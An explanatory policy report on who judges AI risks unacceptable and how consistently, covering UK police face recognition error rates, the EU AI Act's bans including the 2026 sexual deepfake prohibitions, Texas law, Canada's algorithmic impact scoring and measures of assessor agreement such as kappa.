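# Who decides what counts as unacceptable AI risk, and how reliably

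## What it takes to call an AI risk unacceptable

Several kinds of rules now classify certain AI risks as unacceptable. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of uses. Companies that build the most capable models publish thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. Scientists and diplomats have proposed international red lines, which are limits meant to hold however large the expected benefits. All of these rules need an assessor, a person or body that judges how risky a system is. The assessor may be an employee, a lawyer, a company committee, an auditor or a government institute.

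Calling an AI risk unacceptable depends on five decisions: which harm matters, how much of it is tolerable, what observable sign indicates it, how to measure that sign, and who judges the result and acts. The assessor who calls a risk unacceptable has often made only one of these decisions. People who share the same fear can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree on any one of them.

### Police face recognition, one decision at a time

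Police forces, including those in Britain, use face recognition in two ways. Live systems scan people as they walk past a camera and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a still image, such as one from a shop's security camera, with photographs the police already hold.

Critics and police start from different harms. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objects to the scanning itself. Police cameras had scanned more than three million people in London within a year, and the group called the prospect of more "disproportionate and chilling". The European Commission's guidelines raise a similar concern. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they warn that a "feeling of constant surveillance" may keep people away from public assemblies, and that technical failures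 may discriminate by race, sex or age. London's Metropolitan Police reports on false alerts, where the system flags somebody who is not on the list. Greater accuracy can reduce one harm while worsening the other, because a more accurate camera causes fewer wrongful stops but is also a better tool for surveillance.

The College of Policing, which issues guidance to British officers, says that in most scenarios live face recognition should produce no more than one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass the camera. *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, a BBC report, put the Metropolitan Police's rate at 0.0003% across more than three million faces, which works out at about ten people. The College's limit would have allowed about 3,000. Neither figure answers people who object to mass scanning itself, because their concern is that three million people were scanned. EU legislators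 set no error rate and instead made acceptability depend on the purpose of the search. They banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to find particular victims or missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes.

The false alert rate is only one possible sign. The College's version divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number who walked past, which gives a small figure because nearly all passers-by are of no interest to the police. Dividing by the number of alerts instead would give the chance that a flagged person is the wrong one, which is much higher. *LFR understanding the results* (Essex Police, 2026) summarises two studies of the force's live algorithm. Neither found excessive false identification, but both found disparities in how well the algorithm made correct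 identifications. An assessor who looks only at false alerts would pass that system, even though its missed matches raise questions.

The choice of sign also explains why two accounts of the same test can sound so different. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the retrospective facial recognition system that all UK police forces share. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reported that the system returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database, and that it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported from the same test that, at certain settings, the system produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

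Every live facial recognition system has a match threshold, the similarity score above which it reports a match, and the operator chooses it. When the laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live algorithm, it estimated about one false alert per 6,000 people at the default threshold of 0.6, as Biometric Update reported in *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. There were no false alerts at 0.64 but more at 0.58 and 0.56, where they were more frequent for Black people. The length of the watchlist also affects the results, so testers vary both. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a 2026 test of another algorithm by the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, covered three match thresholds and watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 faces. It found no statistically significant demographic differences at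 the two stricter thresholds.

Someone then has to interpret the result. Of the roughly ten false alerts in London, eight concerned Black people. The Metropolitan Police, which was assessing its own results, called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, and the alerts were independent, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance about once in 18 times. If a quarter were, that would happen about once in 2,400 times. A sample of ten can be quite informative when the imbalance is this large.

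A body that judges a risk can back down when acting on it would hamper its own work, as happened with the retrospective system. Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs had known since September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the change had reduced the bias, so doubt about the measurement was not the reason for the reversal.

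Under EU law, a judge or an independent administrative authority, rather than the police, must authorise each live use of facial recognition in advance. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Each member state must pass its own law before its police can use the technology, so the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries. Britain is also moving towards outside oversight. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement of 4 November, promised a watchdog that could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

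### Hazard, risk and tolerance

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, risk and risk tolerance, which people run together in ordinary speech. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the AI Act defines it in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Risk tolerance is the most risk that a decision-maker will accept. In the police example, the camera and its software are the hazard, the chance and seriousness of a wrongful stop make up the risk, and one in 1,000 is the tolerance. Strictly speaking, that tolerance is incomplete because it includes a probability but no severity. A live system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist, and he says police detained him for 30 minutes. Under the one-in-1,000 tolerance, that detention counts the same as a ten-second glance from an officer.

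Older industries define unacceptable risk more precisely, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

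AI companies did not appear to have limits of this kind when Koessler and colleagues looked. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still mostly used a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Many also judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline varies, and can be human performance, the company's previous model, or whatever competitors have already released. If every company compares its models with its rivals' latest ones, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

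There is a good argument for setting a numerical risk limit in advance, because a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk it finds. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, the company is then tempted to understate its risk estimate, which is far easier than changing a written limit. They also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than airlines or manufacturers.

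### Lines on uses, capabilities and computing power

Rule-makers can limit what people do with a system, what a model can do, or how much computation goes into training it.

The EU's restriction on police face recognition is defined by how the system is used. It applies only when the system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The same device may be able to run both live and after-the-fact searches, but only the live ones fall under the ban. An assessor examines purpose and setting, and hardly needs to know how good the software is.

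A line on a capability depends on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. A company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon needs special safeguards, even if nobody has ever asked it to. Such a line is convenient because the company can test the model before release without studying its customers. But risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability lines are poorly suited to some harms, including harms to fundamental rights, which performance tests do not reveal. For example, an accuracy test of a police camera would not measure people's fear of being watched.

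The AI Act sets a computing-power threshold for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a model is not banned, but its provider must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

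Two engineers with access to the training records would nearly always agree on which side of 10^25 a model falls. But Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute roughly predicts capability, and capability roughly predicts risk. If a developer trains two models with identical compute but filters dangerous virology out of the data for one of them, the presumption treats the two alike. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capability from less computation, so the capability that a fixed threshold represents changes over time, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary.

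Legislators saw this weakness and allowed for judgement above and below the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may try to show that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. But both have to apply the concept of high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when others overtake it, without becoming any less dangerous.

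### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguish between a measure's validity and its reliability. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure as valid if it closely reflects the concept it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results across different users, occasions and conditions. The paper's example is software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Developers often train it on re-arrest records, which clerks can count with little disagreement. But arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest well and still predict reoffending badly.

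The 10^25 line is also highly reliable but weakly valid. An estimate of the actual risk would be the most valid basis for a decision, but Koessler and colleagues judge such estimates still highly unreliable. Capability tests are somewhere between the two. They therefore recommend using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, stating a risk tolerance, using that tolerance to decide where capability thresholds should go, and making everyday decisions mainly on capability. This is a sensible compromise as long as assessors can agree on whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

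### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to check is to give two assessors the same systems and count how often they agree. When unacceptable systems are rare this flatters them badly, because two people who wave nearly everything through will agree nearly all the time. Kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

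A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that two assessors sort 100 systems into those to ban and those to allow:

| | Second assessor bans | Second assessor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor bans | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First assessor allows | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two assessors both ban 4 of the 100 systems and both allow 84, so they agree on 88%. Each bans 10% of the systems, so if they had picked at random, they would both have banned 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both allowed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, agreeing on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which means their agreement is a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

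If each assessor had banned half of the systems, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. So a kappa means little unless we know what share of systems the assessors banned, and comparing kappas from two studies with very different shares is risky. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two assessors. The intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems rather than from differences between assessors or noise.

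For anyone drawing a red line, the 84 systems in the table that both assessors allow matter less than the 16 that at least one would ban. The assessors disagree on 12 of those 16, so whether each of the 12 is banned depends on which assessor reviews it. One of the two must be wrong about each, so between them they make at least 12 mistakes. They may make more, since both could be wrong about the four systems they agree to ban.

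## Bans written into law

Lawmakers can take part of this judgement away from assessors by banning specific practices in advance. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act now prohibits ten. Article 6 defines a larger class of high-risk systems, which providers may sell only if they meet strict requirements. Someone must still decide whether a particular system fits the description, and the company that built it usually decides first.

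### How the list came about

In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed banning four uses of AI: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live face recognition by police in public places. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse because of the rating.

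In December 2022 the Council, where national governments negotiate, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and the ban on exploitation to protect people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted to ban predictive policing, the scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as religion. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools.

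Live face recognition divided the two institutions most. The Commission's draft had allowed police to use it for three purposes. One was finding suspects in any of the 32 offences covered by the European arrest warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament voted to remove every exception, and governments wanted to keep them. In December 2023 the negotiators kept the exceptions, cut the list to 16 offences, raised the qualifying sentence to four years and required authorisation in advance. Parliament had also wanted to ban most searches of recorded footage, but these were classed as high-risk instead.

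It is hard to see how measuring risk could produce this result. Ranking crimes by severity might justify the longer prison sentence, but the final list includes environmental crime and omits arson, which was on the longer list.

The same negotiations narrowed the ban on emotion recognition from four settings to two. Employers may not use software to read workers' emotions, but border authorities may use similar software on migrants if it meets the high-risk requirements. Several respondents to a 2025 consultation asked the European Commission to ban the migration uses too. The Commission turned them down for now in its first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), because it found no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak.

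The negotiators who banned emotion recognition at work did not have to meet such a test. The Act sets out criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list but none for adding bans, so the Commission had to infer those from the law's purpose. It settled on two conditions, neither of which refers to the probability of harm. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not already cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

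### What Article 5 now prohibits

| Prohibited practice | Origin | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions | Commission, 2021 | "significant harm" |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Commission, 2021; widened by the Council | "significant harm" |
| Generating realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent | Added in 2026 | "reliably prevent" |
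| Generating child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 | "reliably prevent" |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Commission, 2021; widened to companies | "unjustified or disproportionate" |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Parliament, 2023; narrowed | "solely" |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Parliament, 2023 | "untargeted" |
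| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Parliament, 2023; narrowed | "safety reasons" |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Parliament, 2023 | "infer" |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Commission, 2021; exceptions renegotiated | "strictly necessary" |

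Each entry is shorthand for several conditions, and a system escapes the ban if it fails to meet any one of them. The ban on manipulation has five, with the words that need judgement in italics:

1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or *purposefully manipulative* or *deceptive* ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to *materially distort* people's behaviour by *appreciably impairing* their ability to make an informed decision.
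4. As a result, they make a decision that they *would not otherwise have made*.
5. The decision causes, or is *reasonably likely* to cause, *significant harm* to them or to others.

A fraudster might clone a young man's voice and phone his grandmother to ask for money. The call is plainly deceptive, but according to the Commission's review, the ban covers such scams only if there is a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss, and if the financial harm is significant. The Act gives no figure for significant harm, and a loss of €300 might be significant to a pensioner but trivial to a surgeon.

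More conditions mean more chances to disagree. If two assessors agreed 90% of the time on each of the last four conditions, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four in only 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Their final verdicts would match more often, because two people can clear the same system for different reasons.

A practice can also do serious harm and still fall outside the bans. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation did not already cover apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, because the apps do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

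### What the 2025 guidelines settle

The Commission published guidelines on the original eight bans on 4 February 2025, two days after those bans began to apply. They are most useful where they illustrate a distinction with an example. An employer may use a camera to detect that someone is smiling, but not to infer that the person is happy. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not cover its customers. For subliminal techniques, the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) cites the guidelines' example of images that flash up during a video too quickly for viewers to notice consciously. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that the guidelines also identify where the bans overlap with other EU laws.

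The guidelines clarify that a system can count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for instance if it learned the technique from its training data. Under the guidelines, significant harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and assessors should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. The guidelines include no method for weighing these factors against each other and no threshold for how much harm is enough. More than a year later, the Commission still planned to monitor how member states interpret significant financial harm in practice.

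The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. National governments must still take the guidelines into account when they set penalties.

### The two bans added in 2026

In May 2025 the Commission asked national governments whether the list needed changing. Most of those at the meeting saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that nobody yet had experience of the bans in practice. A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, just over 10% of which proposed further bans. The Commission assumed that everyone who left the question blank was satisfied with the list, so the consultation is weak evidence of support for it.

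The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents that an AI-driven database had collected, mainly from press reports, between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About a fifth were relevant to Article 5, because a ban might cover them or they resembled banned practices. The Commission could not classify some incidents because their summaries were too short, and it declined to give exact proportions. It identified sexual deepfakes, including those of children, as a harmful practice missing from the list of bans.

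Public attention came early in 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The EU's existing law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, applies to an AI tool inside a service such as X but may not apply to a separate "nudifier" app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

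Members of the European Parliament therefore pushed to add a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to fill it. On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to ease the duties on industry and add the ban, according to Köver (2026) in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The incident data supported the ban, but lawmakers did not wait for the Commission's review, which is dated 20 May and recommends further analysis of the "potential regulatory gap" that negotiators had already agreed to close.

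The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and both new bans have applied since 2 December. A provider breaks them by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks them by offering a system that lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, if the system's design or capabilities make it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A user breaks them only by using a system to make the material.

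The second way is unusual for Article 5 because it depends on what a system can produce. It can therefore apply to a general-purpose chatbot, so an assessor has to test the model and its safeguards. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get around the blocks. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and users make a million attempts a day, the service still produces 1,000 images daily. The regulation does not specify whether such a filter is reliable enough.

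In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but wanted lawmakers to keep legitimate uses out of it. The group also warned against holding open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and alter, liable for every misuse by others. Köver explains that under the new rules, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version.

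Guidance on the new bans is late again. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines when the bans took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Who decides that a system breaks a ban

Providers are the first to judge whether their own systems are banned. Article 5 does not require anyone to approve a system before it goes on sale, though certain live police searches need authorisation in advance.

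National market surveillance authorities can investigate. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) calls them the primary enforcers of the new bans, and Köver describes the same arrangement. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the Act.

For the largest companies, however, the Omnibus moved the decision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office now has exclusive power over providers when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. There are some exceptions, such as law enforcement systems. Grok, whose case did most to bring about the ban, appears to meet both conditions, so it would fall to the AI Office. A small nudifier site running on someone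 else's model would stay with a national authority.

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. It can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from the company. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to reply. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines. Companies fined by a national authority can challenge the fine in the national courts, which can refer questions about the meaning of the Act to the Court of Justice.

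Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized businesses. A nudifier site with an annual turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which may not deter its owner much.

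Public enforcement of the original bans began only on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans took effect. The guidelines noted that, in the meantime, people affected by a prohibited practice could still ask a national court to stop it. There is little enforcement to report so far. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had completed its first checks, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), from October, concerns incidents at AI laboratories, which none of the bans in Article 5 cover. One government had earlier suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws dealt with the danger well enough.

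### The high-risk class

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Its use can also be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

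The Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, but only if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In its review, the Commission applied this test to cameras that detect traffic offences and left them off the list, partly because a traffic fine is milder than a criminal conviction. This is closer to risk assessment than any of the reasoning behind Article 5, though it compares risks without quantifying them.

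Providers can also exempt their own systems from the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. Software that converts job applications into a standard format would probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

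The provider assesses whether its system qualifies for the exemption, documents the assessment and enters the system in an EU database. It has an interest in finding that the system qualifies, since the exemption spares it most of the high-risk requirements. A market surveillance authority can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Until 2026 the database entry had to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. The Omnibus deleted that requirement, so outsiders can see which of the four grounds a provider relies on but have to ask an authority to investigate the reasons.

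The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to revise their compliance plans.

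The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, with examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk class. The guidelines were still in preparation in May, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft had appeared by the time the Omnibus became law. The Commission left many borderline cases to these guidelines. Respondents had asked, for example, about software that screens tenants or decides who can have a phone contract. Political deepfakes are another open case, since they might count as systems intended to influence an election. Guidelines can clarify whether an existing entry covers such a system, but they cannot add a new entry.

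### The trouble with the pyramid

The Commission says the Act sorts AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Officials and lawyers often draw these as a pyramid, with the few banned practices at the top. The drawing suggests that someone measured each system's risk and placed the system on the matching level.

In the law itself, the categories overlap. An emotion recognition system used outside work and education, for example, is high-risk and also carries a duty to inform the people it observes. A companion chatbot could fall under a ban if it manipulates users, under the high-risk rules if it reads their emotions, and under the transparency rules in any case. General-purpose models have separate rules and their own code of practice, and do not appear in the pyramid.

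The top level of the pyramid also does not contain the most dangerous systems. An AI component in a medical device is legal under the high-risk rules even though its failure can kill a patient, while software that guesses whether office workers are bored is illegal. "Unacceptable" here means that lawmakers considered a practice incompatible with European values. That is a legitimate reason for a ban, but it is not based on a calculation of the probability and severity of harm.

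There are still strong arguments for fixed lists. A company that makes software to rank job applicants can learn from Annex III that its product is high-risk without estimating how much harm it will do. If the law simply prohibited "unacceptable risk", each provider would apply its own risk tolerance. A list also leaves the choice of values to politicians who can be voted out.

The certainty a list provides depends on its wording. Two lawyers are much more likely to disagree about whether harm is significant than about whether an office is a workplace. Researchers have tested how consistently people apply these legal categories. Lists also go out of date. Nudifier apps had been spreading for years before the EU banned them, and every change to Article 5 requires new legislation.

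### Texas: bans that depend on intent

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans some of the same things as Article 5 of the EU AI Act, including social scoring by government bodies and AI systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others. But most of the Texas bans depend on what the developer or user intended, whereas a harmful effect can be enough to violate the EU's ban on manipulation.

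The difference matters most for sexual deepfakes. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful ones. That covers a dedicated nudifier app but would be very hard to apply to a general chatbot, which has many other purposes. An assessor in Texas needs evidence of the developer's intent and does not have to decide how reliable a filter must be. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

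## Impact assessments that assign a risk level

The EU and Texas describe the practices they ban, while Canada's federal government scores the risk of its own software. Before a department can use an automated system to make or support a decision about a client, such as whether to grant a visa, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four risk levels. The level determines which safeguards the department needs and who has to approve the system.

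### How answers become a level

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision of the governing rules, makes the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme responsible for completing, approving and publishing the assessment. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch.

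The current questionnaire, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from 28 May 2026. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Twenty questions, worth up to 52 points, cover the system's impact on things such as people's rights, health and income, and how long the effects last. Sixteen questions about data are worth up to 55 points. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

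According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set these weights by judging how significant each question was relative to the others. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which counts as "moderate impact". No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how low scores on other questions can offset a grave harm.

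| Level | Score | Peer reviewers | Who makes the final decision about a client | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must | Deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must | Treasury Board |

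The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The duties in the table come from the 2024 draft, and the numbers of reviewers match those in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. From Level II upwards, the department must also explain to anyone it turns down which factors led to the decision. A system at Level IV is still legal, but the department has more to do before launching it.

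### An example at the boundary

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as whom the department consulted, whether it keeps audit trails, and how clients can appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, may deduct 15% from its risk score. There is no partial deduction, so a department with 61 points gets none.

Suppose a department is building software to assess disability claims, and its answers add up to 135 risk points, or 80%. With 61 mitigation points, the system is at Level IV. One more mitigation point lets the department subtract 15% of 135, which leaves 114.75 points, or 68%, and puts the system at Level III. The department then needs one reviewer instead of two, and its top official can approve the system without asking ministers, even though the software may treat claimants exactly as before. A department that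 earns the deduction reaches Level IV only if its risk score before the deduction is around 89% or higher.

The answer to a single risk question can also change a system's level. A system with 129 risk points (76%) and no deduction is at Level IV, and with three fewer points it would be at Level III. The question about the type of decision is worth up to eight points.

The instructions also require teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where a low score means fewer safeguards, but on the risk questions a department that never checked for a problem can score lower than one that checked and found it.

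The Secretariat says that adding the required safeguards does not change a system's level, and that only a new assessment can. But the department must complete a new assessment before launch anyway, and any safeguards it has added by then can count towards the deduction.

### Who can refuse

No score in the Canadian scheme requires anyone to refuse a system. Ministers decide whether to approve or refuse a system at Level IV, and the department itself decides at every other level.

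Peer reviewers cannot block a launch. The department selects them, checks them for conflicts of interest and may pay them. They should first confirm the impact level and, if the questionnaire answers look wrong, pause until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The assistant deputy minister considers their report before launch. At Level II, the same official is also responsible for the questionnaire and approves the system.

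### Two methods without a score

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), the organisation's staff aimed for "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems likely to pose significant risks. The published version, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), has no such fixed criteria. Users may choose a numerical method, a qualitative one or a mixture, and may skip or reorder the steps.

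A team that follows the whole method starts by listing features of the system and its setting that make harm more likely. It then identifies possible harms and considers how serious and how probable each one is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether it is reversible. Next, the team decides whether to continue at all, a step called triage. HUDERIA provides "zero questions" for this decision, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the available data are good enough. If the project continues, the team can consult the people affected, assess the harms in more detail and draw up a mitigation plan.

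Triage under HUDERIA can end a project if the team finds that the risks outweigh the benefits or that the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. The second finding works like a red line. But HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, so only the body that wanted the system can refuse it, unless a national law gives that power to someone else.

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment is compulsory for some organisations. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe six things:

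- how they will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs

The organisation then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 includes no score, pass mark or approval step. An organisation could describe a serious risk to tenants or patients, notify the authority and start using the system, although the authority could still investigate under other parts of the Act. Lawmakers postponed this duty and other high-risk requirements to December 2027, and the AI Office is still developing a template for it, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to publish more detailed guidelines alongside the template.

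### What a score does for consistency

With a fixed scoring rule, identical answers always produce the same risk level. An outsider who disputes a Canadian result can point to the answer that caused it. Two HUDERIA teams could agree on every fact about a system and still reach different verdicts, because one multiplied severity by probability and the other reached its rating by discussion. Two Article 27 assessments might not contain comparable verdicts.

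But a scoring rule cannot make two teams give the same answers, and people often disagree when they rate likelihood and severity. The Secretariat seems aware of the problem, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists a guide meant to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers. Canada's published assessments cannot show how large the problem is, because measuring agreement with kappa requires at least two independent assessments of the same system, and only the department that wants a system assesses it.

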